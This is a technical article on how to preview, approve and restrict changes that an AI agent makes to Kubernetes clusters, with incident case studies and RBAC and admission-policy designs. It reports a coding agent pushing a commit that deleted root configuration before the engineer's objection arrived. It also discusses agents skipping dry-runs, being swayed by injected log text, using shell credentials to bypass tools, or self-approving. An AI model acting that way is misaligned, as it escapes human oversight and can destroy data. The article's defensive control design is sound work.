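An operator is a controller written to manage one particular application or service, usually through custom resources. Karpenter is an operator that rents machines from Amazon's cloud for a cluster and gives them back when the cluster no longer needs them. An object called a NodePool describes which machines it may use. Suppose the agent removes a machine type from the list:

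```
         - key: node.kubernetes.io/instance-type
           operator: In
-          values: ["m5.large", "m5.2xlarge"]
+          values: ["m5.2xlarge"]
```

According to Karpenter's *Disruption*, a machine that no longer matches its NodePool has "drifted", and Karpenter replaces it. Karpenter starts any new machine it needs, moves the Pods off the old one and terminates it in the Amazon account. The orders-db data is on separate disks, which Kubernetes can attach to the new machine. Anything a Pod wrote to the old machine's own disk is usually lost.

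The diff alone doesn't show which NodePool edits have this effect:

| Edit | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Remove a machine type that is in use | Karpenter replaces the machines of that type |
| Add a machine type | None, because the existing machines still match |
| Set a time limit for emptying a machine (terminationGracePeriod) | Karpenter replaces the pool's machines |
| Change the pool's priority or size limits | No replacement |
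| Change the consolidation policy from "WhenEmpty" to "WhenEmptyOrUnderutilized" | No drift, but Karpenter may now remove machines that still run Pods |

The time limit is the most surprising because it looks like a safety setting. Machines can also drift without any edit, for example when Amazon publishes a new system image that matches the pool's settings.

An administrator can delay Karpenter's reaction by setting a disruption budget of zero for drifted machines before making the edit. They can then check how many machines Karpenter marks as drifted and raise the budget to one. This is close to a preview, because Karpenter itself works out which machines are affected.

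Crossplane, an operator that represents cloud resources such as databases and storage buckets as Kubernetes objects, does nearly the opposite. If the agent edits a database's region, the API server accepts the edit and the diff shows the new region, but the database stays where it is because Amazon can't change the region of an existing database. Crossplane's *Managed resources* contrasts this with Terraform, which would delete the database and create another. Deleting the Kubernetes object does delete the database, unless the object's management policies leave out "Delete".

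Crossplane can delete a cloud resource after an edit to a different object, the Composition. A Composition is a template from which Crossplane builds a set of resources by running small programs called functions. If the functions stop returning a bucket that they returned before, Crossplane deletes the bucket. The `crossplane render` command runs the functions on local files and prints the resources they would produce. Comparing that output with the live objects shows which ones Crossplane would delete, without accessing the cloud account.

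### Operators that deleted more than anyone asked for

The makers of Karpenter and Crossplane describe intended behaviour. In several incidents, an operator deleted things that nobody had meant to remove.

InfluxData sells a hosted database, which it installs on its clusters with Argo CD. An Argo CD object called an Application records which folder of manifests belongs in which cluster. According to the root-cause report in InfluxData's *EU-Central-1 is down*, a developer adding a new Application typed "idpe" instead of "iox" in its name, which gave it the same name as the Application that ran the company's main product. Argo CD treated this as a new definition of the existing Application and deleted the product from production.

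The reviewers had looked at the generated file, where the new Application appeared as added lines. A diff against the live object should have shown an existing Application switching to another folder. That would have been a much better clue, although it wouldn't have listed the databases about to be deleted.

A one-line change at CERN, the European physics laboratory, took thousands of websites offline (Barros and Henschel, 2023, *When One Line Took Thousands of Websites Offline*). The line only disabled one version of the website software Drupal, but deploying it triggered a bug in the deployment tool, which connected a production operator to the staging environment, the test copy of CERN's systems. That operator manages the life cycle of projects and can delete them.

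CERN had protected the operator against a missing reply from the service it consulted, but not against a valid reply from the wrong service. The normal process included manual validation in staging, where a component that wrongly connects to staging would look healthy.

*How to Not Destroy Your Kubernetes Clusters* (Ding, 2022) describes an incident at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, in which an operator deleted every Service in a cluster of 2,000 machines and 30,000 Pods. A test engineer had created a load-balancer object with a name longer than 63 characters and then deleted it. The company's modified Kubernetes accepted names of up to 127 characters. The operator used the object's name as a label to find the matching Services, but its standard code library couldn't handle a label that long and returned an empty selector, which matches everything.

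Those Services included the ones behind admission webhooks, so about 70 minutes later the cluster could no longer create Pods. The cluster didn't recover until 22:25, more than five hours after the deletion. A dry-run would have printed one line for the load balancer. The inventory from the previous section wouldn't have helped either, because the operator, whose code hadn't changed for 90 days, chose its targets by label while it was running.

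Faults like this aren't rare. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 412 real failures in 13 mature operators and traced 52% of them to the operator's interactions with something else. The largest categories were interactions with the managed application (42% of those failures) and with the cloud platform (30%). For example, a PostgreSQL operator promoted a standby copy of the database that was still starting, which left the database unavailable. The team's testing tool then found 86 new bugs in six popular operators. So a reviewer may not predict what an operator will do, even after reading its documentation.

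### Actions with no useful preview

Some actions can't be previewed with a diff. "kubectl exec" has no dry-run mode, and its effects depend on the program inside the container. To preview the deletion of old rows from orders-db, the agent's tool can run the statement inside a database transaction, read the number of affected rows and roll the transaction back. This can briefly lock the rows. The tool also needs a list of permitted statements, because some databases commit commands such as "DROP TABLE" immediately, so they can't be rolled back.

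A dry-run of a Job that runs a database migration is more misleading because it succeeds. The API server returns a complete Job object, with the command in plain text, but doesn't run the command.

The agent may also change a cluster without sending it any request, by pushing a commit to Git. Blended Labs' *How I took down prod* describes an incident on 29 June 2026 involving Flux, which, like Argo CD, makes a cluster match files in Git. A coding agent investigating a failed deployment found two blocks that seemed to define the same thing. It said it would remove one and pushed the commit. By the time the engineer wrote "wait, don't delete that", Flux had already read the commit. Flux was set to delete anything missing from Git, and the missing block was the root configuration for everything else.

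Blended Labs describes the other applications both as deleted and as frozen, so it isn't clear how much stopped running. Either way, no rule about kubectl would have prevented it. Where Flux or Argo CD applies changes automatically, the preview has to run on the pull request, and the agent shouldn't be able to push to the branch that the tool reads.

### Trying an action on stand-ins

Researchers have built systems that try to show the consequences of a change before it is made. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents one called GuardedAct, which repairs failing applications and tests each proposed repair on a simplified copy first.

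In GuardedAct, a language model receives a diagnosis, a graph of which services call which, and recent measurements, and returns a ranked list of repairs. The repairs are limited to five types: restarting a service, draining it, shifting traffic, limiting the request rate and rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct then builds a small container, called a stub, to stand in for each service. The stubs replay the last five minutes of measurements, the system applies the repair to one of them, and a simulator passes the effects along the graph for 60 simulated seconds.

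From this it estimates the "blast radius", the damage to other services:

```
B(a) = sum of w(s) × p(s|a), over services within 3 hops of the target
```

Here w(s) is the share of traffic that service s handles, scaled from 0 to 1. The second factor, p(s|a), is the fraction of the simulated minute that the service spends degraded after action a. A service counts as degraded if the response time of its slowest 1% of requests rises by more than 50%, or if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

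Suppose a restart of checkout would degrade a shopping-cart service with weight 0.8 for 15 seconds and a receipts service with weight 0.5 for 30 seconds. With durations in minutes, the blast radius is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45.

A second formula decides whether the repair runs without a human:

```
RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / Bmax) × (1 − r(a))
```

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidates for the same incident. r(a) is a fixed score for how easily that type of action can be undone, from 0.90 for a configuration rollback to 0.10 for a restart. If the result, the "rollback confidence", is at least 0.6, the repair runs; otherwise a person reviews it.

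Dividing by Bmax makes an action's score depend on the other candidates on the model's list. If the worst candidate has a blast radius of 0.9, restarting checkout scores 0.55 and goes to a person. If the list also includes a candidate with a blast radius of 1.5, the same restart scores 0.73 and runs automatically. A configuration rollback can never score below 0.90, so it always runs, whatever the simulation found. A fixed limit on B itself would avoid both problems.

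Cai and colleagues tested the system on a demonstration social network with 30 Pods, using five kinds of fault and 100 trials of each:

| | Model acts directly | Fixed runbook | Five action types, no simulation | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services degraded by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
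| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

More than half of the drop in damage, from 25.6% to 14.2%, came from restricting the model to five types of action, before any simulation. The rest is harder to attribute to the simulation because GuardedAct also sent 35% of its actions to people. Cai and colleagues don't report what those people decided or how long they took.

Two of the results also conflict. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3, which lets more repairs through, raised recovery to 94%. Removing the threshold lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points. Cai and colleagues attribute the second result to risky actions that caused further failures, but those should have affected the first result too.

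GuardedAct's stubs replay measurements instead of running the services' code. They include no orders or disks, and none of the autoscalers and operators from the cases above. Measurements from five quiet minutes don't show how checkout would handle a sale, and the blast radius can't include a nightly job that is missing from the service graph. None of the five action types edits a selector or deletes an object. GuardedAct therefore estimates how problems spread between services, which a dry-run can't do, but it gives no information about most of the effects in this section.

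### Acting, watching and reverting

Instead of predicting the effects, a system can let the change run and undo it if things get worse. Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, include such a controller in a framework that breaks a test cluster on purpose and scores how well an agent repairs it:

1. Before the agent's change runs, the controller saves a snapshot of the current state.
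2. The change runs on the real cluster.
3. For some seconds afterwards, the controller watches the service levels, which are targets for measurements such as error rate and response time.
4. If they get worse, it restores the saved state and gives the agent a short reason, which the agent reads before its next step.

After two reverts in the same scenario, a third attempt waits for a human. The controller handles one object at a time, and only Deployments, ConfigMaps (objects that hold settings) and Secrets. Larger changes need approval, which a program simulates in the tests.

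Nobody has yet published a test of the controller itself. Odmark and colleagues tested whether an agent does better when it can look up reports of past incidents. In their main experiment, with 60 runs per condition, the average score was 0.801 with the reports and 0.762 without, a difference that isn't statistically significant. They give no figures for how many bad changes the controller caught, how many good ones it reverted or how long customers would have waited.

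The controller would help less with the four edits above than one might expect. The Service and the NodePool are outside its scope, and the autoscaler would probably have restored the replicas without it. The old checkout Pods would keep working despite the nonexistent image, so the controller would detect no drop in service and leave the stalled rollout in place.

Watching the cluster only briefly after a change also misses delayed damage. If checkout reads its settings from a ConfigMap at startup, a faulty edit has no effect until the Pods next restart, perhaps weeks later. ConfigMaps are among the few objects that the controller covers.

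A revert can't restore deleted data, because the snapshot of a Kubernetes object records only its fields. For one of the orders-db claims, those fields are a name, a size and a type of storage. If the disk is gone, applying the snapshot creates a new, empty disk of the same size.

According to InfluxData's *Deleting Production in a Few Easy Steps (and How to Fix It)*, its engineers began to revert the faulty change but stopped almost at once, because Argo CD would have created a new copy of the product without any customer data. The disks had survived under the "Retain" policy, so the team recreated the claims by hand and connected them to the old disks. They restored one component, whose volumes were gone, from an hourly backup. Full service returned after just under six hours, with no data lost.

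CERN also reset its configuration to the last working state 39 minutes after the deployment, but that didn't bring the websites back. Its main page returned that evening and the other cluster resources the next afternoon, from backups and retained volumes. Blended Labs recovered in about 11 minutes by reverting, because it had lost only configuration and Git had a full copy.

### Replica clusters

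A copy of the cluster with a real API server and real controllers shows reactions that neither a dry-run nor a stub can. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) uses such a copy to test recovery actions before applying them to the affected system. A small copy of the shop would show the empty Service, the stalled image pull and the autoscaler restoring the Pods, if it had the same autoscaler settings and access to the same image registry.

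Some ways of reducing the resources the copy needs also remove these effects. KWOK, a tool that simulates machines, lets a laptop imitate a cluster with thousands of them, but their Pods don't run containers, so a Pod whose image doesn't exist would appear to start normally. Habibi and Leon-Garcia used KWOK only to test scale, and measured repairs on a live cluster of four machines.

The trial on the copy also needs to check more than whether the Pods come back. Red Hat's *Testing operator reconciliation with operator chaos* (2026) notes that Pods almost always come back because Kubernetes restarts them, and that an operator manages Services, Secrets, permissions and webhook settings as well. The agent's tool can list every object before and after the trial and compare the lists, using the same code as for a deletion inventory.

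Operators are the hardest part of a cluster to copy. Without cloud credentials, Karpenter can't terminate a machine, so the trial shows nothing useful. If the operators have production credentials, a trial edit could terminate or delete real resources. The copy needs its own cloud account, and somebody has to check that its operators use it, since CERN's outage began with an operator connected to the wrong environment.

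### Fidelity, cost and risk

| Method | Fidelity | Cost per change | Risk to the live cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side dry-run | Exact for admission and validation, nothing after storage | One request | Almost none, apart from bugs like OpenShift's |
| GuardedAct's simulation | Rough estimate of how trouble spreads between services | About 8 seconds, plus keeping the service graph up to date | None during the simulation, but a wrong pass runs in production |
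| Snapshot, watch and revert | Real controllers, data and traffic, for as long as the watch lasts | The length of the watch | Customers suffer the fault until the revert, and deleted data stays deleted |
| Replica cluster | Real controllers, without production's traffic or all its data | Minutes, plus a second cluster | None if its credentials are separate |

Odmark and colleagues ran 60 trials on a small local cluster in about five hours for $30 to $60 in model fees. Each trial took about five minutes, including the time the agent spent investigating the fault, and cost $0.50 to $1.

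Watching and reverting gives the most realistic evidence and costs the least. It suits edits whose old state is stored entirely in the object, such as the Service's selector or checkout's image (if the watch also checks that the rollout finished). It is a poor choice for a storage claim, a NodePool or an Argo CD Application, because the controller may destroy something before the first measurement arrives. For those, the agent should first try the edit in a replica and confirm that the disks have the "Retain" policy and a recent backup before changing the live cluster.

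## When the previewed change is not the one that runs

A preview shows what one request would do to the cluster as it is at that moment. An agent's plan often contains several requests, each of which changes the cluster for the next, and hours can pass between the preview and the real run. A dry-run can therefore reject a sound plan, or pass one that later makes changes its reviewer didn't see in the preview.

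### A sound plan that fails its dry-run

As with the earlier shop-test manifest, a Deployment fails its dry-run if its namespace doesn't exist yet. A new type of object adds a second dependency. Suppose the agent also has to give the test copy of checkout its own backups, which makes four objects:

| Object | What it needs | Dry-run | Real run, in this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace shop-test | Nothing | Succeeds | Succeeds |
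| CRD for the type BackupSchedule | Nothing | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Deployment checkout | The namespace | Fails: namespace not found | Succeeds |
| BackupSchedule for the test copy | The namespace and the CRD | Fails: no matches for kind | Succeeds once the server offers the new type |

A user on the Atlassian Community forum posted output with the same pattern. The dry-run reported the namespace as created, then printed three errors because it didn't exist, and the build pipeline stopped the deployment.

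The BackupSchedule fails earlier than the Deployment because kubectl first looks up the API address for the object's type, and that address doesn't exist until the server has stored the CRD. Helm's *custom resource definitions* explains that the "--dry-run" option of Helm 3, a package manager for Kubernetes, doesn't support CRDs for the same reason, because a CRD changes how the server behaves and a dry-run can't install it.

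An agent that mistakes these errors for faults in its manifest may move the objects to an existing namespace to get a clean result. If it picks "shop", the preview shows an edit to the live checkout. If it picks a different namespace, that namespace's rules and quota apply instead of those for shop-test.

The errors can also hide real faults. The Deployment's request fails on the missing namespace before the validating rules run, so the dry-run wouldn't show that the image comes from a forbidden registry.

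Splitting the plan is safer. The reviewer approves the namespace and the CRD, the agent creates them, and the other two objects then get a proper dry-run and a second approval. An empty namespace is easy to remove, but the CRD needs more care because it applies to the whole cluster. If an older version already exists, the agent's version would change the type for every team.

### A plan that passes and then fails

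The opposite happens with limits that several requests share. Suppose the agent is moving orders-db to faster disks safely, by first copying the data to new volumes. It needs two new claims of 100 GiB each. The shop namespace's resource quota allows 350 GiB of storage, and orders-db already uses 200 GiB.

| Request | Storage in use before it | Total with the new claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
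| Dry-run, first claim | 200 GiB | 300 GiB | Passes |
| Dry-run, second claim | 200 GiB | 300 GiB | Passes |
| Real run, first claim | 200 GiB | 300 GiB | Succeeds |
| Real run, second claim | 300 GiB | 400 GiB | Fails: exceeded quota |

Each dry-run checks the quota without using any of it. After the real run, the shop is paying for one new disk that it can't use yet. Kubernetes doesn't undo the first request, so the agent has to delete the claim or ask for a larger quota.

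The agent's tool can catch this by reading the quota's limit and current use, then checking whether current use plus all the new claims exceeds the limit. It needs to do the same sum for quotas on Pods or memory, even for a single Deployment, because the API server checks those quotas only when the ReplicaSet controller creates the Pods.

### What kubectl, Argo CD and Flux do about order

kubectl leaves the order to the user. The GitHub user ringerc, in *Wait for a CRD type to deploy before deploying resources*, reports applying a monitoring package that contained both CRDs and objects of the new types. The first attempt failed with "no matches for kind", and the same command succeeded when repeated. Server-side apply didn't help, and the "--wait" option covers only deletions.

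According to Kubernetes, the address for a new type can take a few seconds to appear, and a condition called Established shows when it is ready. An agent's tool can wait for that between the two stages:

```
kubectl apply -f crd.yaml
kubectl wait --for=condition=Established crd/backupschedules.example.com
kubectl apply -f schedule.yaml --dry-run=server
```

Argo CD sorts the objects itself, creating namespaces first and custom resources last within each stage, according to Argo CD's *Sync Phases and Waves*. If the CRD is part of the same deployment, Argo CD skips the dry-run for objects of the new type. The bundle then deploys without anyone having previewed the BackupSchedule.

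A dry-run can fail when something else has to install the CRD first. An engineer's blog post, 75asu's *ArgoCD Validates Everything Before Syncing Anything* (2026), describes a deployment meant to install an operator that would then install a CRD. Argo CD ran its dry-runs before applying anything and stopped at an object of the missing type, so it never installed the operator.

Argo CD's SkipDryRunOnMissingResource annotation lets a deployment proceed when a resource's type is not yet installed in the cluster. 75asu advises against it because it would also remove the check from all later deployments. According to Argo CD's documentation, however, the annotation skips the dry-run for missing types, so the check should return once the CRD exists. The first deployment still runs without a preview of that object.

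75asu's *Designing a Flux Dependency Chain That Doesn’t Fight Itself* (2026) describes the same deadlock in Flux. Flux applies CRDs before most other objects, as the options in Flux's *Kustomize Controller* show, but that only helps if the CRD is in the files. The remedy in Flux's *Kustomization* is to put the operator in one bundle and the objects that need it in a second bundle with a "dependsOn" setting, so that Flux waits until the first is ready before it applies the second.

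Neither Argo CD nor Flux previews the whole sequence. Argo CD leaves some objects unchecked, and Flux applies part of the plan before it checks the rest. If the BackupSchedule is faulty, the namespace and the CRD will already exist before anyone finds out.

### When the object changes after approval

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to raise checkout from three replicas to five before a sale. The agent previews the change at 14:00, and the diff shows the replica count going from three to five. By the time the reviewer approves it at 14:40, customers have arrived early and the autoscaler has raised the count to eight. Applying the approved change would then remove three Pods while traffic is high.

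A colleague, another agent or a change to the cluster's own rules could cause the same problem. For example, if the security team moves its internal registry at 14:20, the webhook will give the next release an image address that differs from the one the reviewer saw.

A request's effect can change even when the request and the object stay identical. For example, a developer can push a new build to the registry under the existing tag "checkout:2.5", and the approved request will then start that build instead of the expected one. The agent can prevent this by specifying the image by its digest, a hash of its content.

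### Preconditions

An agent can include in its request the resource version it saw. If the live object has changed since then, its version will no longer match, and Kubernetes will reject the request with error 409, "Conflict".

How a client sets this condition depends on the type of request:

| Request | Precondition | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| PUT (replace) | Resource version in the new object | The object has changed |
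| PATCH (edit) | Resource version in the patch, optional | The object has changed |
| JSON Patch, one format for PATCH | "test" lines that compare chosen fields | One of those fields has changed |
| DELETE | UID, resource version or both, optional | A different object now has that name, or the object has changed |
| POST (create) | None needed | An object with that name already exists |

Most of these checks are optional, and the usual commands leave them out. The version check inside `kubectl diff` protects only the diff. A later `kubectl apply` fetches the object again and calculates a new patch from its current state. The agent could show a diff at 14:00 and apply a different change at 14:40, even if the file and command stayed the same.

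"kubectl apply" creates an object if it doesn't exist and edits it if it does, so a change previewed as a creation can run as an edit. If a colleague creates a Deployment called "checkout-web" after the reviewer approved a new one with that name, the agent's apply will edit the colleague's Deployment. "kubectl create" would fail instead.

"kubectl scale" does accept a condition, and it would have helped with the sale:

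```
kubectl scale deployment/checkout -n shop --current-replicas=3 --replicas=5
```

With eight replicas running, this command fails.

"kubectl delete" makes no such check. The Kubernetes reference warns that if someone updates an object at the moment of deletion, "their update will be lost along with the rest of the resource". After a longer delay, the command can delete a different object with the same name. Suppose the agent proposes deleting a failed Job called "orders-migrate". Before the approval arrives, a colleague deletes it and starts a corrected Job with the same name. The agent's command then kills the new database migration halfway through.

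The API can prevent this, but the agent's tool has to send the request itself, because kubectl has no option for it:

```
DELETE /apis/batch/v1/namespaces/shop/jobs/orders-migrate

{"apiVersion": "v1", "kind": "DeleteOptions",
 "preconditions": {"uid": "6f1c0a52-..."}}
```

The new Job has a different UID, so the API server returns a conflict and the migration continues.

A precondition covers only the object named in the request. If a colleague adds a second database to the shop namespace, the Namespace object's resource version doesn't change, so an approved deletion of the namespace would also delete the new database. If a volume's reclaim policy changes from "Retain" to "Delete", the Namespace's resource version again stays the same, and the approved deletion would delete the volume too.

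### Binding the approval to the request

An approval should therefore apply to one exact request and to the state of the cluster that the reviewer saw. The agent's tool can enforce this in six steps:

1. **Record the request.** The tool stores the cluster's address, the identity, the HTTP method, the URL and the body, byte for byte. The body includes the precondition.
2. **Record the state.** It adds the UID and resource version of each object that the plan names, and the object that the dry-run returned, without the fields that differ on every run. For a deletion, it also adds the inventory and the storage settings.
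3. **Compute a hash of the record.** A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. The reviewer's approval refers to this hash and has an expiry time.
4. **Check again just before the run.** The tool repeats the dry-run, collects any inventory again and compares the results with the record. If anything differs, it refuses to run the change.
5. **Send the stored request.** The model passes only the hash, so it can't retype the command and add an option on the way.
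6. **Mark the approval as used.** Otherwise, a request that creates a Job with a generated name could run twice.

The repeated dry-run in step 4 catches changes that the resource version doesn't reflect, such as the webhook's new registry address. The webhook could still change between that dry-run and the real request, a gap of perhaps a second. The response to the real request contains the stored object, so the tool can compare it with the approved one and raise an alarm if they differ.

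When a conflict occurs, the tool has to go back to step 1. Many client libraries offer a helper that fetches the latest version and tries again, and Kubernetes recommends retry logic for ordinary programs. Here, an automatic retry would defeat the purpose of the preview. In the sale example, it would fetch the new count of eight and then cut it to five.

When a plan has several requests, the tool checks all the recorded resource versions before sending the first request, so that it doesn't stop halfway because an object had already changed. If two requests edit the same object, the second has to use the resource version that the first returned. If a later request fails, the tool should stop and report which requests have already run.

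Teams that deploy from Git can partly check that the reviewed change is the one that runs, because a commit hash identifies the exact files and Flux reports the hash of the commit it last applied. But the files may not determine everything that runs, since Flux can fill in variables from ConfigMaps and Secrets in the cluster, and a file can refer to manifests on another server. Flux's `--no-remote-bases` option forbids such references. The reviewer should therefore approve a hash of the final manifests. A commit hash also doesn't cover the live objects, so a change that was harmless when previewed can undo an emergency fix made before it is applied.

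### What this costs during an incident

An ordinary patch takes one request, and this procedure takes four: a read and a dry-run for the preview, then another dry-run and the real write. The extra requests add little overhead. Repeating the review when the object keeps changing takes much more work.

The resource version changes for reasons that don't matter to the reviewer. The controller writes the Deployment's status into the same object, so a Pod that becomes ready or crashes also changes the version. If changes arrive at random, the chance that an object stays the same during a review is:

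```
P = e^(−t/m)
```

Here t is the length of the review and m is the average time between changes. Suppose checkout's Pods are crashing and its Deployment changes every 10 seconds on average. With a one-minute review, P is e^(−6), or about 1 in 400. Nearly every approval would be out of date before the agent could use it.

A narrower precondition solves most of this. With JSON Patch, the agent can test only the fields that the decision depends on. To release a fixed version, 2.6, it could send:

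```
PATCH /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/shop/deployments/checkout
Content-Type: application/json-patch+json

[
  {"op": "test", "path": "/metadata/uid", "value": "7c0e91d4-..."},
  {"op": "test", "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/name",
   "value": "checkout"},
  {"op": "test", "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
   "value": "mirror.example.com/checkout:2.5"},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
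   "value": "registry.example.com/checkout:2.6"}
]
```

Crashing Pods and autoscaling no longer block the change. The patch tests the container's name because JSON Patch finds list entries by position. If a colleague has put another container first, the patch fails instead of changing the wrong image.

But the reviewer may not have seen the combination of settings that runs. A colleague could lower the memory limit during the review, and the patch would still apply alongside that edit. Testing the whole Pod template, at "/spec/template", prevents this. If people edit the template once an hour during the incident, a one-minute review has a 98% chance of finishing before the next edit.

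The comparison in step 4 has to become narrower in the same way. It should ignore the status block and, for an image change, the replica count:

| Change | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| New image | The object's UID and its Pod template |
| New replica count | The UID and the current count |
| Deleting a Deployment | The UID and the list of objects that depend on it, apart from Pods |
| Deleting a claim or a namespace | The UIDs, the claims and the reclaim policies, and the list of objects that people created |

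The last two rows leave out Pods because controllers replace them so often that a list of Pod names would be out of date within seconds.

When the tool refuses a change, it can save the reviewer time by showing only what is new since the approval. The object's ownership records help identify the source of an edit. In LearnKube's example, they show that a program called "kubectl-patch" set the replica count at 19:10. A reviewer who sees that the autoscaler or a named colleague made the edit can often decide in a few seconds.

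An engineer may still want to skip these checks while the shop is offline. That is reasonable for a new image or a higher replica count, because a second patch can undo the first. It is a bad choice for deleting a claim, because a mistake can lose the shop's orders, while waiting another minute does little harm.

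## Permission to preview is permission to change

Everything so far assumes that the agent, or the tool it uses, is allowed to run a dry-run. Kubernetes allows this only for an identity that may also make the change. "Authorization for dry-run and non-dry-run requests is identical", according to the API documentation from Kubernetes, which gives this RBAC rule as its example:

```
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
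  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["patch"]
```

An agent that needs this rule to preview a new image for checkout can also release the image. The preview request differs only in having "?dryRun=All" at the end of its address. Kubernetes' *Authorization* doesn't list the dry-run parameter among the request attributes used to make a decision, so RBAC treats both requests the same way.

An identity that can run `kubectl diff` on a manifest can also apply it, because both commands need `get` and `patch` for an existing object and `create` for a new one. To preview the deletion of the shop namespace, the agent needs permission to delete it.

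### The read-only agent

A cautious team usually starts its agent with a role that allows only "get", "list" and "watch", like the Pod reader in Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*. Such an agent can investigate a fault in checkout and write a corrected manifest, but if it tries a server-side dry-run, the API server returns error 403.

The GitHub user seboudry (2023) reports this problem in *plugin requires PATCH verb when using three way merge*. A deployment pipeline used a "read only" service account to run helm-diff, a plugin that shows what a Helm upgrade would change. The command failed with the plugin's three-way merge, which takes the live object into account, because the account couldn't patch. Without that option, the plugin compares the new manifests with those Helm stored at the last release, which requires fewer permissions but misses any edit made directly on the cluster.

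The quick fix is to add "patch" to the role. This makes the safety check work, but it also lets the agent damage the shop, which it couldn't do before.

### Why there is no separate permission

Kubernetes could have added a "dry-run" verb. The idea doesn't come up in the design thread Pelisse (2018) started, *Create dry-run query parameter on CREATE/UPDATE/PATCH/DELETE handlers*, and the Kubernetes design proposal doesn't include one. The thread's participants worried that a server that didn't support the parameter would ignore it and carry out the request. Pelisse therefore wanted the parameter in place early, and at first suggested that its presence should trigger a dry-run, even if written as "dry-run=false". Two other developers found that odd.

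The same worry is a good argument against a weaker permission that allows only dry-runs. On a server that ignored the dry-run flag, as OpenShift's image servers did, an identity with that permission could have deleted objects. Dry-runs also disclose data, because the API server returns the complete object after a patch. An identity that could only dry-run patches on Secrets could still read the passwords in any Secret whose name it knew.

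### Telling the agent to dry-run first

Many teams will settle for an instruction in the agent's prompt to run a dry-run and show the diff before changing anything. This is useful, and the agent will probably comply most of the time. But the API server has no record of whether a dry-run came first, and it accepts the real request either way. The agent may omit the flag, or decide during an outage that a dry-run blocked by a badly configured webhook isn't worth fixing. Text in a log file that the agent reads might also persuade it to skip the step.

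A tool that always adds the dry-run flag is better, but only if the agent has no other route to the cluster. An agent with a shell can usually read kubectl's credentials and use them to send its own requests.

Three arrangements avoid relying on the agent's compliance.

### A separate program makes the change

In this arrangement, the agent keeps its read-only role and submits a manifest to a separate program, the executor, which has its own service account, shop-executor, with write permissions in the shop namespace. The executor runs the dry-run, the diff and any deletion inventory, and sends the result to the agent and the reviewer. After approval, it sends the stored request using the hash procedure from the previous section.

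Somebody has to build and run the executor, and it needs to accept more than manifests, because the agents in SREGym mostly patched and restarted resources. It also needs to take these requests as structured data. If it accepts command lines, the agent can add an option such as "--force-conflicts".

The executor also has to do some of the work of RBAC, because the API server now checks the permissions of shop-executor, not those of the agent that proposed the change. If one executor serves the whole company, the shop's agent could propose a change to another team's database and get a preview with no errors. The executor therefore needs its own list of which agent may propose what. It also needs its own log of which agent proposed each change, since the cluster's audit log will record shop-executor as the author of all of them.

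The weak point is the executor's credentials. Kubernetes warns that anyone who can create Pods in a namespace can run them under any service account there. Suppose shop-executor is in the shop namespace and the agent proposes this:

```
     spec:
+      serviceAccountName: shop-executor
       containers:
```

If a reviewer approves that line, the code in the checkout containers can change the shop without any preview. Keeping the executor in its own namespace prevents this, because a Pod can use only the service accounts in its own namespace. Approval must require a credential that the agent doesn't have, or the agent could approve its own proposals.

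### The agent may send only dry-runs

RBAC can't distinguish a preview from a change, but a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can. The team gives shop-agent a role with write permissions and adds a rule that rejects its real writes:

```
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-dry-run-only
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
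    - apiGroups: ["*"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE", "DELETE", "CONNECT"]
      resources: ["*/*"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: only-the-agent
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username ==
      'system:serviceaccount:shop:shop-agent'
  validations:
  - expression: "has(request.dryRun) && request.dryRun"
    message: "shop-agent may only send dry-runs"
---
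apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: agent-dry-run-only
spec:
  policyName: agent-dry-run-only
  validationActions: [Deny]
```

The Kubernetes field reference defines the variable "request" as the attributes of the admission request, and the 2018 proposal gave that request an optional dryRun field. If the field is missing, the expression is false and the API server denies the request. For any other user, the match condition is false, so the API server skips the policy. Without that condition, the policy would reject every real write in the cluster, including those from controllers.

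The pattern "\*/\*" covers types and their subresources, whereas "\*" alone would let "kubectl scale" and "kubectl exec" through. The binding has no selector, so the rule applies everywhere. Narrowing it by label would be a mistake because, according to the Kubernetes documentation, users can escape an object selector by setting labels themselves.

Admission doesn't see every request:

| Request from shop-agent | Does admission run? | Result |
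|---|---|---|
| Create, patch, replace or delete, as a dry-run | Yes | Allowed, if the other rules agree |
| The same, for real | Yes | Denied |
| exec, attach, port-forward | Yes, as CONNECT | Denied, because they have no dry-run |
| get, list, watch | No | RBAC alone decides |
| Reading a Pod's logs | No | RBAC alone decides |
| Any change to a policy or its binding | Policies can't match these types | RBAC alone decides |

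The last row exists so that a bad policy can't lock administrators out of the cluster for good. It also means that an agent with permission to delete the binding could switch the rule off. A role confined to the shop namespace can't grant that permission, since policies and bindings are cluster-wide types.

The rule prevents the agent from using "kubectl exec", even for harmless reads such as looking at a configuration file inside a container. It also has to be in force before the write role exists and stay in force until that role is gone. In *KEP-5681*, Käldström (2025) criticises the general pattern of granting too much in RBAC and taking it back in admission, partly because it requires this strict ordering. Another objection is that the restriction doesn't appear when somebody asks the API server what an identity may do. For shop-agent, "kubectl auth can-i patch deployments" would still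 return "yes", and an administrator auditing roles would find an agent with full write access.

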